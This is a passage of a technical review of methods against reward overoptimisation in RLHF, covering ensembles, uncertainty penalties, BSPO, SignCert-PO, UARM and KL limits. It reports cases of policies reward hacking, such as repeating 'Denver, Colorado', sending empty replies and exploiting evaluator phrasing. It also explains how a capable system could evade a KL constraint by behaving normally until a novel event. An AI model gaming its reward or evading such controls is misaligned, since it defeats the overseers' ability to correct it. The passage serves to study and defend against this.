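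The UP-RLHF method subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance. This makes tuning easier because the standard deviation is in the same units as the reward. If all rewards doubled, the multiple could stay the same, whereas λ in μ − λσ² would have to be halved. UP-RLHF also subtracts the average uncertainty of the responses seen so far from each response's uncertainty, so the penalty is centred near zero. The training program minimises the KL term directly, using the squared log ratio, instead of including it in the reward, so that the two penalties do not interfere when advantages are calculated.

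The group tested UP-RLHF on Reddit summaries, training a 1.3-billion-parameter policy against an ensemble of five LoRA reward models, with a 6-billion-parameter gold model. With the ensemble's mean as the reward, the policy still clearly overoptimised. Adding the uncertainty penalty kept the uncertainty of the policy's responses within a narrow range and eliminated overoptimisation in four repeated runs. It also lowered the learned reward and raised the gold reward. Both versions used the same ensemble, so the improvement came from the penalty, not averaging.

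UP-RLHF also reached a higher gold reward than ordinary RLHF in a question-answering test with Llama 2. The gold model in that test had 3 billion parameters, fewer than the 7-billion-parameter reward model it was used to evaluate, but its training data were broader. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty may be too conservative about good responses just outside the familiar range. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, AdvPO beat a LoRA ensemble with an uncertainty penalty on 65.5% of dialogues and lost on 19.0%, so the success of the penalized ensemble seems to depend heavily on the setting.

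### Later comparisons with much smaller gains

Two later papers compare their own methods with ensembles, and in both the ensembles gave little or no improvement. Sun and colleagues' method, PURM, lowers the reward by a multiple of the overlap measure described earlier. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO against reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and used GPT-4o mini to compare the policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

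Wang and colleagues trained a policy with half a billion parameters against a reward model with 184 million, repeated each run with five random seeds, and used no KL penalty. A separate reward model supplied the gold reward, measured as the improvement over the starting policy. Both papers report the best result that each method reached during training:

| Reward used in training | Best win rate against GPT-4o | Steps to best win rate | Best gold reward |
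|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, PPO | 49.1% | 640 | 1.20 |
| Single reward model, GRPO | – | – | 1.27 |
| Ensemble mean | 47.0% | 896 | 0.94 |
| Ensemble minimum | 50.3% | 896 | – |
| Ensemble with uncertainty penalty | 47.8% | 896 | 1.00 |
| Overlap penalty (PURM) | 54.7% | 960 | – |
| Wasserstein regret method | – | – | 1.43 |

The first two result columns come from Sun's group and the last from Wang's. In both experiments, the uncertainty penalty did only slightly better than the mean of the same ensemble.

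PURM's own penalty worked best with a coefficient of 10. With a coefficient of 0, PURM did about as well as an ordinary reward model, and at 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. Penalising the standard deviation directly did worse than penalising the overlap, so PURM's advantage may not carry over to other methods that output a mean and a variance.

The method that Wang's group proposes does not lower uncertain rewards. It considers every set of rewards whose total difference from the learned rewards is at most a budget w. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into another, reduces to this limit here because only average rewards matter. Ordinary robust optimisation would choose the policy with the best worst-case reward. The adversary then spends the whole budget on lowering the reward of the policy's most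 common response, so the policy maximises

Σ_i π_i r̂_i − w · max_i π_i

This favours spreading probability evenly, whatever the ranking of the responses. In the three-response example with w = 2, the best policy is uniform.

Wang's group instead minimises the worst-case regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the same set of rewards. The adversary now gains most by raising the reward of a promising response that the policy neglects, and the worst-case regret is

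w + max_i (r̂_i − wπ_i) − Σ_i π_i r̂_i

With w = 2, the best probabilities are 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133, so the policy spreads its probability but keeps the responses in order. In training, the method adds a bonus to responses that score well but have low probability, and it raises the budget as the KL divergence from the reference policy grows. In the main experiment, optimising the worst-case reward reached a gold reward of 0.79, while minimising the worst-case regret reached 1.43.

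The regret method needs no ensemble, but it doesn't account for which responses are uncertain. In the three-response example, if response 1's true reward is 1.0, the method's policy has an average true reward of 1.227, below the reference policy's 1.267. In experiments, a simpler variant that gave the whole bonus to one sampled response reached 1.17 and did worse than GRPO. When Wang's group used a better reward model, which agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs instead of 85.7%, the results of most methods became similar.

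### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement may come from when the researchers measured performance. Coste and colleagues report the gold reward at the end of a fixed amount of training or sampling, by which point a single reward model had already led to overoptimisation. The two later papers report the peak. A method that delays the decline without raising the peak would therefore do much better than a single reward model by the first measure but no better by the second. In Sun and colleagues' results, which fit this explanation, ensembles moved the peak from step 640 to step 896 but barely changed its height. The delay is still useful, because engineers who lack a gold reward cannot see the peak and may train past it.

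The ensembles also differed in quality. Coste's group built its members from the same network as the single reward model. Wang's group built five from small general-purpose language models, such as DistilBERT and MiniLM, while its single reward model had already learned from human preferences before further training on gold labels. That ensemble may have scored low because its members were weaker, so its score is little evidence about aggregation. It is fairer to compare the uncertainty penalty with the mean on the same members, where the penalty gained 0.06.

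Label noise probably matters too. When small networks train for five epochs on data with a quarter of the labels flipped, each ensemble member can fit the random errors differently. Disagreement is then large and closely related to error, which helps both averaging and an uncertainty penalty. Larger reward models may instead share their mistakes, and no rule for combining scores can correct an error that every member makes. Hahami and colleagues cite correlated members and small ensembles to explain why Eisenstein's group found that taking the minimum score could do worse than taking the mean.

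Tuning is a more likely explanation than the missing KL penalty in Wang's experiment. Coste's group found that the minimum and the uncertainty penalty improved on a single reward model even without a KL penalty, although some overoptimisation remained. Wang's group tried several settings for its own method but describes only λ = 1 for the ensemble, and Sun's group took λ = 0.5 from earlier work. Since the best λ depends on the scale of the rewards and on how well the variances match the errors, a value that worked for one ensemble may be far too small or too large for another.

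## Shrinking or blocking single updates the reward model cannot support

An uncertainty penalty changes the reward of a whole response. PPO and GRPO then turn rewards into advantages, which make individual tokens or responses more or less likely. Some recent methods leave the reward unchanged and intervene at this later step. BSPO blocks tokens that the reward model's training data do not support, while SignCert-PO and UARM shrink the updates for responses whose scores look unreliable.

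### BSPO: a minimum value for unsupported tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, so reinforcement learning can treat each token as an action a. The state s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and Q(s, a) is the average return after writing a. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a distribution b(a|s), the probability that token a comes next in the responses used to train the reward model. A token is supported if b(a|s) is above zero.

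The standard way to estimate Q is to apply the Bellman operator T repeatedly. It replaces each value with the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next action:

T Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E_π[Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the state after a, and the policy chooses a′. BSPO changes the operator for unsupported tokens:

- if b(a|s) > 0: T_b Q(s, a) = T Q(s, a)
- otherwise: T_b Q(s, a) = Q_min

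Here Q_min = r_min/(1 − γ) is the return from earning the lowest possible reward at every step, so no token can have a lower value.

Suppose a supported token leads to a learned reward of 1, an unsupported one leads to 5, and Q_min is −15. Ignoring discounting, a policy that picks each half the time gives the preceding token an ordinary value of 3 and a modified value of −7. Training moves the policy away from the unsupported token. Once the policy never picks it, the preceding token's ordinary and modified values are both 1. BSPO therefore eventually gives supported tokens undistorted values, whereas an uncertainty penalty also lowers the reward of familiar responses on which ensemble members disagree.

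Dai and colleagues prove that repeated use of the modified operator converges to a single set of values. If training alternates between computing these values and switching the policy to the highest-valued token in every state, the policy's average reward rises each round until the policy is the best one that uses only supported tokens. The theorem uses the learned reward and does not assume that the reward model is accurate on supported responses, so the policy can still overoptimise there.

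BSPO's rule resembles SPIBB's, but SPIBB leaves a rarely seen action at its reference probability, while BSPO pushes an unsupported token's probability towards zero even if the reference policy uses that token.

A neural network gives every token a positive probability, so a threshold of zero would exclude nothing. BSPO uses 10⁻⁴ instead. The reward model supplies b through its original next-token head, which is kept and trained alongside the new reward head with almost no loss of accuracy. PPO's value network then learns a floor value of −15 for any state immediately after an unsupported token. Performance was similar with floors from −10 to −25 and thresholds from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, but improvement was slower with thresholds of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷.

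In practice, the block is weaker than the theorem suggests. PPO's advantage estimate combines predicted values with the reward the finished response received, in proportions set by a parameter λ. In the published algorithm, a token's advantage includes the predicted value of the next state, multiplied by γ(1 − λ). The floor of −15 therefore contributes −0.75 when γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a common choice, and nothing when λ = 1.

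### Does support predict accuracy?

To test the idea, Dai's group collected the responses that a policy produced during ordinary PPO training and paired each with the starting policy's response to the same prompt. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs when the collected responses contained only supported tokens, but on only 58.10% when they contained unsupported tokens. Two more runs with different random seeds gave 71.56% against 62.25%, and 74.81% against 59.01%.

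The gap is consistent, but its cause is less clear. A response counts as unsupported if even one token falls below the threshold, so long responses are more likely to be unsupported, and PPO's responses grew towards the maximum length during training. Responses from late in training have also been selected more strongly for high learned reward. Some of the lost accuracy may come from length or from this selection, in which case removing the rare tokens would not restore it.

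The main policy experiments started from Alpaca-7B, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model and learned reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. With all three reward models, BSPO's gold reward rose throughout training and ended higher than every alternative's, including a KL penalty and ensembles of four. The number of unsupported tokens per response stayed low with BSPO but rose sharply in the other runs as overoptimisation began. BSPO's gold reward also kept rising at KL divergences where runs with a KL penalty were already overoptimising.

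Another test used GPT-4o instead of the gold model as judge. BSPO's win rate against the starting policy was 57.5% after 79 steps and 61.5% after 158. Between the same two points, the win rate of ordinary PPO fell from 50.8% to 46.8%, and that of PPO against the minimum of an ensemble fell from 53.2% to 51.8%. When 15% of the reward model's training labels were wrong, every method's gold reward was lower, but BSPO still did best.

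### SignCert-PO: how easily an advantage changes sign

GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and compares their rewards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant called Dr.GRPO, in which the advantage A_j of response j is its reward minus the group's average. An error in the size of A_j only changes the speed of learning, but an error in its sign makes a bad response more likely or a good one less likely. SignCert-PO therefore measures the smallest change to the reward model that would flip the sign.

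Let the reward be wᵀh plus a constant, where h is the response's feature vector and w holds the weights of the reward head. The constant cancels when one subtracts the group average, so

A_j = wᵀ(h_j − h̄)

where h̄ is the average feature vector of the group. Changing the head from w to w + δ changes the advantage by δᵀ(h_j − h̄). Among all changes of a given length, the one that points directly along or against h_j − h̄ has the largest effect, equal to ‖δ‖ · ‖h_j − h̄‖. The sign flips when this reaches |A_j|, so the smallest change that can flip it has length

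Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

Ono and colleagues call this the certified sign-preservation radius. They then assume that the head may be wrong by up to ε in any direction, and replace each advantage with its worst case. This moves A_j towards zero by ε · ‖h_j − h̄‖, which is the same as multiplying it by

ρ_j = 1 − ε/Δ_j

In each batch, ε is set at a chosen quantile of the radii, for example the value that 40% of them fall below.

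The features from earlier sections, clarity and legal content, serve for an example. Let w = (1, 0.5) and ε = 0.3, and take four responses whose average features are 2.5 and 2:

| Response | Clarity | Legal content | Reward | Advantage | ‖h − h̄‖ | Radius Δ | Weight ρ | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | +1.0 | 1.80 | 0.55 | 0.46 | +0.46 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 2.06 | 0.24 | −0.24 | +0.12 |
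| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −2.0 | 1.80 | 1.11 | 0.73 | −1.46 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 5.0 | +1.5 | 4.03 | 0.37 | 0.19 | +0.29 |

Response 4 has the highest reward because it contains an unusual amount of legal content, but a modest change in the weight on that feature would put it below average. Its new advantage is smaller than response 1's.

Response 2 has a negative weight, so training now makes it more likely even though it scored below average. This happens because SignCert-PO does not stop the weights at zero. With ε at the 40% quantile, it reverses the update for two responses in five. An easily flipped sign is a good reason to ignore an update but hardly a reason to reverse it. Even when the advantage is close to zero, the reversed push is almost ε · ‖h − h̄‖, upward for a response just below the average and downward for one just above.

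### What the radius measures

Because the advantage is wᵀ(h_j − h̄), the radius equals ‖w‖ · |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between w and the response's deviation from the group average. The radius therefore depends only on the direction of the deviation, so a response ten times as far from the average in the same direction has ten times the advantage but the same radius. Responses that deviate exactly along w have the largest possible radius, 1.12 in the example. If training produces responses that are extreme in just the features the head rewards, SignCert-PO gives them the highest weight.

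The radius also does not depend on which features the comparisons covered. In the Bayesian linear head described earlier, the weight on clarity had a variance of 1/26 and the weight on legal content a variance of 1/2. Response 1's advantage is then 1.31 standard deviations from zero and response 4's is 0.53, the same order as SignCert-PO's. If the data had covered legal content well and clarity poorly, the two variances would swap, and the figures would be 0.93 for response 1 and 1.74 for response 4. Response 4 would then be more reliable, but its radius would still be smaller. Ono's group also derives this Bayesian version and notes that it requires the reward model's training data.

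The head's radius also doesn't account for errors in the rest of the network. The paper proves that a radius covering changes to all the parameters can never be larger than the head's, so using the head's radius alone makes signs look more robust than they are. Computing the full radius takes a separate gradient for every response, which used too much memory. Still, when the researchers added random noise to the whole reward model, responses with larger head radii kept their signs more often, with a rank correlation of 0.72, and their signs also agreed more often with the gold model's.

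### SignCert-PO against UWO, BSPO and AdvPO

The main comparison trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts for 2,000 steps. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled the reward model's training data and judged the summaries against human-written ones. Gemma-3-27B-it, which had no part in training, served as a second judge. The table gives average win rates over three seeds:

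| Method | Gold model | Gemma-3-27B-it |
|---|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 13.3% |
| UWO, three smaller reward models | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 21.9% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 25.1% |
| Weights based on \|A\| alone | 54.3% | – |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 43.7% |

The second-to-last row is for a version that leaves out the feature distances and moves every advantage towards zero by the same amount. It achieves about 85% of SignCert-PO's gain over Dr.GRPO, so most of the benefit in this experiment comes from treating near-average responses differently. That requires no estimate of uncertainty beyond the size of the advantage.

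Much of SignCert-PO's lead over Dr.GRPO also depends on when it is measured. During training, Dr.GRPO peaked at winning 55.8% of comparisons before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and finished at 60.0%. SignCert-PO mainly prevented the decline, and its best policy scored about 6 percentage points higher than Dr.GRPO's best.

The baselines may not be at their strongest. Ono and colleagues found no public code for BSPO or AdvPO, so they wrote their own. They tuned every method on the same prompts and gold model used for the final scores, but tried six quantiles for SignCert-PO, three thresholds for BSPO and four settings for AdvPO. SignCert-PO's results depended heavily on the quantile, and at 0.1 it won only 20.3%, no better than Dr.GRPO.

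Other settings gave smaller gains or none. On the same summaries with Qwen2.5-1.5B, BSPO did best, and SignCert-PO reached 66.0% at its best quantile, against 66.9% for Dr.GRPO. With a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policy, SignCert-PO reached 89.0% and Dr.GRPO 87.3%, with one run of each. When the researchers generated twenty times as many comparisons for the Pythia-1B reward model, SignCert-PO did worse than Dr.GRPO at every quantile, though they suspect that this reward model had overfitted.

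An alternative is to retrain the reward model on the policy's current responses during training. This raised Dr.GRPO from 21.0% to 57.6% in the main setting, close to the result for SignCert-PO without retraining. Combining SignCert-PO with retraining gave 62.3%, so their benefits overlap considerably.

Ono's group also varied the KL coefficient β for Dr.GRPO between 0 and 0.2, but no setting reached SignCert-PO's highest gold reward. The group concludes that the KL penalty controls how far the policy moves, while SignCert-PO controls which directions it moves in. As the KL divergence grew, the reward model's agreement with the gold model dropped towards 50% on Dr.GRPO's responses but stayed around 60% on SignCert-PO's responses at the same divergence. This supports the group's conclusion, because only slowing the policy down would not produce such a difference. However, SignCert-PO also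 makes the policy move less at each step, because it shrinks advantages.

### UARM: calibrated intervals in GRPO

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes UARM, which gets its uncertainty from a reward model that predicts a range of ratings. The model learns from numerical ratings instead of comparisons. For each response it outputs a series of quantiles, such as the values below which 10%, 20% and 30% of ratings should fall. The training loss for the quantile at level τ is τ times the error when the actual rating is above the prediction and 1 − τ times the error when it is below. At τ = 0.9, predicting too low adds nine times as much loss as predicting too high by the same amount, so the best prediction is the value that 90% of ratings fall below. The median serves as the reward.

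These quantiles may be systematically too close together or too far apart. UARM corrects this with conformal prediction, which uses held-out ratings to set the width of each interval. Suppose the quantiles form the edges of ten bins and there are 99 held-out responses. For each response, UARM finds the smallest number m such that the narrowest run of m adjacent bins contains the actual rating. For 90% coverage, it takes the 90th smallest of these 99 numbers. If that is 8, the interval for any new response is its narrowest run of eight adjacent bins.

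If the new response comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the interval contains its rating at least 90% of the time, averaged over all responses. Pan and colleagues prove a similar result for individual responses, but only in the limit of infinite data and if the quantile estimates converge to the true values. Neither result covers a policy that has moved away from the held-out data, and the paper warns that severe shifts may make the intervals unreliable.

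In training, UARM converts the width of each interval into a noise variance and compares it with the spread of rewards in the group:

- noise variance: v_i = (width_i / z)², with z = 1.645 for 90% intervals
- signal variance: S = max(0, group variance − average v) + a tiny constant
- new advantage: [S / (S + v_i)] · (r_i − μ) / √S

where μ is the group's average reward. The first factor is close to 1 for a precise reward and close to 0 for a very noisy one. There seems to be a slip in the conversion, because a 90% interval of a normal distribution is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide. Dividing the full width by 1.645 makes every noise variance four times too large.

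The paper illustrates the problem with a request for a brief tip. A good short answer scores 8, and a wordy, heavily formatted one scores 20. The group average is 9, so ordinary GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the wordy one an advantage of +1.66. These figures imply a group variance of about 44. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the wordy answer and 1 for the other three, the signal variance is about 18 and the wordy answer's advantage falls to +0.40.

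The good answer's advantage, however, goes from −0.15 to −0.22. UARM still subtracts the unweighted average and its weights are never negative, so it cannot correct an advantage whose sign an outlier has reversed. Weighting each reward by its precision would give an average of about 5.4, well below the good answer's reward. One very uncertain response can also shrink all four advantages to almost nothing. This would happen if the wordy answer's noise had a standard deviation of 14, because the average noise variance would then exceed the group variance.

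Pan's group tested the reward model on three datasets. Each method ranked the test responses by its own uncertainty, and the group measured prediction errors on the half that it considered most certain. The table shows R², the share of variation in the ratings that the predictions explain:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate, random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
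| Deep ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best competing method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

UARM's intervals therefore identify reliable predictions well on familiar data. According to the abstract, the method also reduces reward hacking and improves alignment, but the experiments include no policy training, so the weighting formula is still untested. Broader tests of online RLHF are left to future work.

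### What each method needs, and the errors it lets through

The methods differ most in what they require. UWO needs several reward models, while AdvPO needs features from the reward model's training data.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSPO | The value of single tokens | The reward model's training responses | Strange responses made of plausible tokens |
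| SignCert-PO | The advantage of each response | The reward head and the current responses | Features that the comparisons hardly covered |
| UARM | The advantage of each response | Numerical ratings, some of them held out | Unfamiliar responses with narrow intervals |

SignCert-PO is the only one of these methods that works with another organisation's reward model when the model's training data are unavailable. It also adds almost no computing time to Dr.GRPO.

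Ono and colleagues give an example of BSPO's weakness. When asked for seven famous places in Colorado, their BSPO policy named a few and then repeated "Denver, Colorado" until it stopped. The response received a gold reward of −28.5. Once a phrase has begun to repeat, each token in the next repetition is likely given the text before it, so a rule that checks tokens one by one may well flag none of them.

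The width of UARM's intervals largely reflects how much ratings vary among similar responses, which is aleatoric uncertainty, so an interval will not necessarily widen for a response unlike any in the data.

None of these methods blocks updates that rest on the reward model's confident errors. The reward model described earlier, which has learned from its comparisons or ratings to reward length without limit, is an example. A very long answer can consist entirely of supported tokens. Length would have a large weight in the reward head, so the answer's advantage would be large and its sign would be hard to flip. Ratings of long answers would be consistently high, so the interval would be narrow. Each method would therefore let the policy keep lengthening its answers.

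None of these methods bounds the policy's total distance from the reference policy, because small updates in the same direction add up. Even under a strict version of BSPO's rule, if the reference policy matched b, a policy could choose tokens with a reference probability just above 10⁻⁴. Each could add as much as 9.2 nats to the distance, so a 100-token response could reach about 920 nats. BSPO's published algorithm and UARM's training objective both retain a KL term, and SignCert-PO's main runs used one with β = 0.01. When Ono's group reduced β to 0.001, SignCert-PO collapsed, as Dr.GRPO did.

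## How each limit behaves outside the training distribution

The reward model tends to become less accurate as training moves a policy away from the preference data, as it did in the BSPO experiments. Users may also send the finished system new kinds of prompts. The limits described so far depend on the reward model's estimated uncertainty, the reference policy's probabilities, or both, and either can be badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

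### Ensembles whose members share a mistake

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much the members of an ensemble need to differ. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five copies at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

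The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores differed much more on responses that one of them had scored highest in a set. Models from the same pretrained copy as that model scored these responses much higher than models from other copies did. Training a policy made the reward models' scores differ more, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

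A shared pretrained copy therefore hides part of the uncertainty. In best-of-n sampling on summaries, the largest reward models gave these win rates over the starting policy:

- single reward model: 85.3%
- five models that differ only in fine-tuning seed: 87.3%
- five models that also differ in pretraining seed: 90%

The judge was a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data as the reward models. With RLHF, the judge's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most often with single models, in many cases with ensembles whose members started from the same pretrained model, and with separately pretrained ensembles only at the smallest size. Scores from a second judge, PaLM 2, which had not seen the preference data, fell in more cases. A gold reward model trained on the same comparisons may therefore miss some of these failures.

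Even separately pretrained members shared some errors. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the dialogue data were lists, so the comparisons gave little reason to favour lists. After RLHF, the share of lists rose to roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers, which avoids errors but makes them less useful. Eisenstein and colleagues found these changes by counting simple features of the output and comparing them with the preference data. The ensemble's score did not reveal the changes because it kept rising.

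### Why a shared network can miss novelty

Reward model ensembles tend to disagree most near the decision boundary, where the preferred response is unclear. Training moves the policy away from that boundary, towards responses that every member scores highly. If the members all extrapolate in the same way, they agree on these responses even when they fall outside the training distribution.

Suppose five heads on one network each reward length, with an average weight of 1 point per hundred words and a standard deviation of 0.02 between heads. The training answers had at most 500 words, and over that range longer answers were better. For an answer of L hundred words, the mean reward is L and the variance is 0.0004L². With an uncertainty penalty of λ = 0.5, the penalized reward is L − 0.0002L², which keeps rising until the answer reaches 250,000 words. Disagreement grows with distance from the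 data, but too slowly to keep answers near the training range, because the training comparisons determined the weight precisely but could not show that the benefit of length would stop.

Heads can also miss anything the network's features leave out. If two responses have the same features, each of the ten heads that Banerjee and colleagues trained gives both responses the same score. *RewardUQ* trains its heads with a penalty for moving away from their random starting weights, which preserves disagreement where the data are sparse but cannot restore information missing from the features.

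Two audits of a simulator for walking robots measured the drawbacks of having prediction heads share a network. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested five heads that predict the robot's next state. Over 100-step forecasts, their disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but greatly understated their size. The true value fell within one standard deviation of the prediction only 4.6% of the time, instead of the expected 68%. Much of this gap arose because the software fed all five heads their average prediction after each step. When each head continued from its own predictions, the figure rose to 33%.

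The companion audit, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), found that the ensemble's members had 89% of their parameters in common. Five independently trained models were 2.0 times better calibrated but still far too confident. These models predict movement rather than reward, and neither audit trained a policy. If the same holds for reward models, the ensemble's spread may underestimate the error by more as the policy moves away from the data, and no fixed λ can correct for that.

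A Bayesian linear head has the same weakness, so it can assign as little uncertainty to a fluent but false answer as to a correct one. Its uncertainty is high only if something new in the answer changes the features in a direction the comparisons did not cover.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) gives two conditions under which uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The output layer must respond to distances between feature vectors, and the network must keep different inputs apart when it turns them into features. A Gaussian process can meet the first condition because it predicts from similar training examples and becomes less certain as an input becomes less like any it was trained on. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) shows that a Gaussian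 process on top of an ordinary network can still fail, because the network may map unfamiliar inputs onto familiar features. The proposed remedy adds a constraint on the network's weights so that distances between features better reflect distances between inputs.

### Errors that the scores cannot reveal

More members do not solve the problem of shared errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each judge's error as a shared part c plus an individual part u. With J judges, the variance of the average score's error is

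Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Disagreement depends only on Var(u), so if the shared variance rises from 1 to 10 as the policy moves away from the data, the average becomes much less reliable, but the judges disagree no more than before.

They also prove that no calculation on the scores alone can detect the part of the error that all the judges share. If five judges all give a response 8 points, it may be worth 8, or it may be worth 3 with every judge scoring it 5 points too high. Because the scores are the same in both cases, telling them apart requires outside evidence or an assumption about the errors.

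In an audit of real judge models, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. This implies an average correlation of 0.56 between their errors, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. Both estimates may be somewhat low, because the audit used another learned judge as the standard, and noise in the standard looks like an error that all the judges share. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, choosing from 32 answers with five judges gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than choosing with one. None of the more elaborate rules, including an uncertainty penalty, clearly beat the plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so small differences would have been hard to detect.

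*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that as a reward model ensemble grows, the true reward of the optimal KL-penalised policy approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all the reward models the training procedure could produce. If the procedure gives unbiased rewards, the policy trained on that average is the best one for that KL penalty. Otherwise, a larger ensemble only brings the policy closer to the optimum for a biased reward.

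Members from different developers might share fewer errors. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics problems without giving it the answers. The reward was the log probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With a single evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. In much longer runs, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, as the policy learned to repeat its answer and describe it as the only logical conclusion.

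The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, as before. They did not test a penalty for disagreement among the evaluators. It probably would not have helped much, because the policy had found phrases that most of the evaluators scored highly.

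### When the reference policy only imitates a trusted one

A KL penalty needs a good reference policy, but not an accurate uncertainty estimate. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a reference policy that has learned to imitate people who can be trusted to avoid some bad outcome. A policy that stays close to this reference does not necessarily behave as those people would.

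If the people never take an action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%, KL(people ‖ imitator), which imitation training reduces, is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because the policy sometimes takes that action.

The group's main theorem describes how a capable system could exploit this. The theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable policy that the people might be following. Each candidate policy starts with a weight of 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in its program, so simpler candidates start with more weight. The imitator raises the weight of candidates that predict the people's actions well, and its own prediction is the weighted average of theirs.

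The argument has four steps:

1. Choose a simple event that has never happened, such as the first snowfall in the system's history.
2. For every candidate, construct a variant that behaves identically until the event and afterwards pursues the learned reward. The variant's program is longer by some number of bits Δ, the same for every candidate.
3. Past data cannot count against the variants, because they have made the same predictions as the originals. Together they have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
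4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives any sequence of reward-seeking actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.

The total KL divergence from switching to the reward-seeking policy is then at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, no matter how long the policy continues. If Δ is 20 bits, the total is at most 13.9 nats. Over 1,000 actions, that averages to about 0.014 nats per action, which would look like almost no movement.

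More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet occurred, and the theorem's limit then rises extremely slowly. The argument assumes that near-maximal learned reward is harmful and that the system can find the policy that earns it, but it does not assume heavy-tailed reward errors. The ideal imitator also cannot be computed, so the theorem does not give a safe KL limit for real language models.

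Using a different distance measure can make matters worse. The same paper considers a limit on total variation distance, which adds up the absolute changes in probability. Under that limit, only actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely, even when the reference policy is the trusted policy.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, as the reference policy. They trained a policy to play a teacher talking with a student, and Mixtral played the student. The reward measured how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1. A hard limit kept the policy's total KL divergence from Mixtral below 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

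The policy, playing the teacher, learned to send empty replies. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and the teacher's silence left room for many of these. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because another empty reply is likely once the transcript is full of them. Suppose Mixtral gives the teacher's first empty reply a probability of 0.2%, the second 10%, the third 60% and each later one 95%. The first three replies then add a total of 9.0 nats, and the next nineteen add a total of 1.0.

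GPT-3.5-turbo preferred Mixtral's own conversations to those of the 10-nat policy 84.7% of the time, and to those of the 20-nat policy 88.7%. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the total limit, silence was about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. A limit that looks strict per token can therefore allow a large change in behaviour.

The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student. If they are right, the policy was more than 10 nats from the human data even though it stayed within 10 nats of the imitator. The experiment did not involve a new event or a very capable system. It used only three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because it earned too little reward. The experiment shows that a policy can exploit simple patterns in a reference model,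 which is one part of the theorem's argument. Uncertainty penalties, RAPO and AdvPO all keep a KL penalty against a similar reference model, so they could have the same weakness whenever the reward model is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low.

### An imitator that asks for help

The group's proposed remedy comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen and Hutter, 2021). A pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible candidate gives it, instead of averaging the candidates. These probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the demonstrator for help with probability equal to the remainder.

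Candidates are ranked from highest to lowest weight. A candidate counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it, where α is a parameter. The table shows an example with three candidates and α = 0.2.

| | Weight | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
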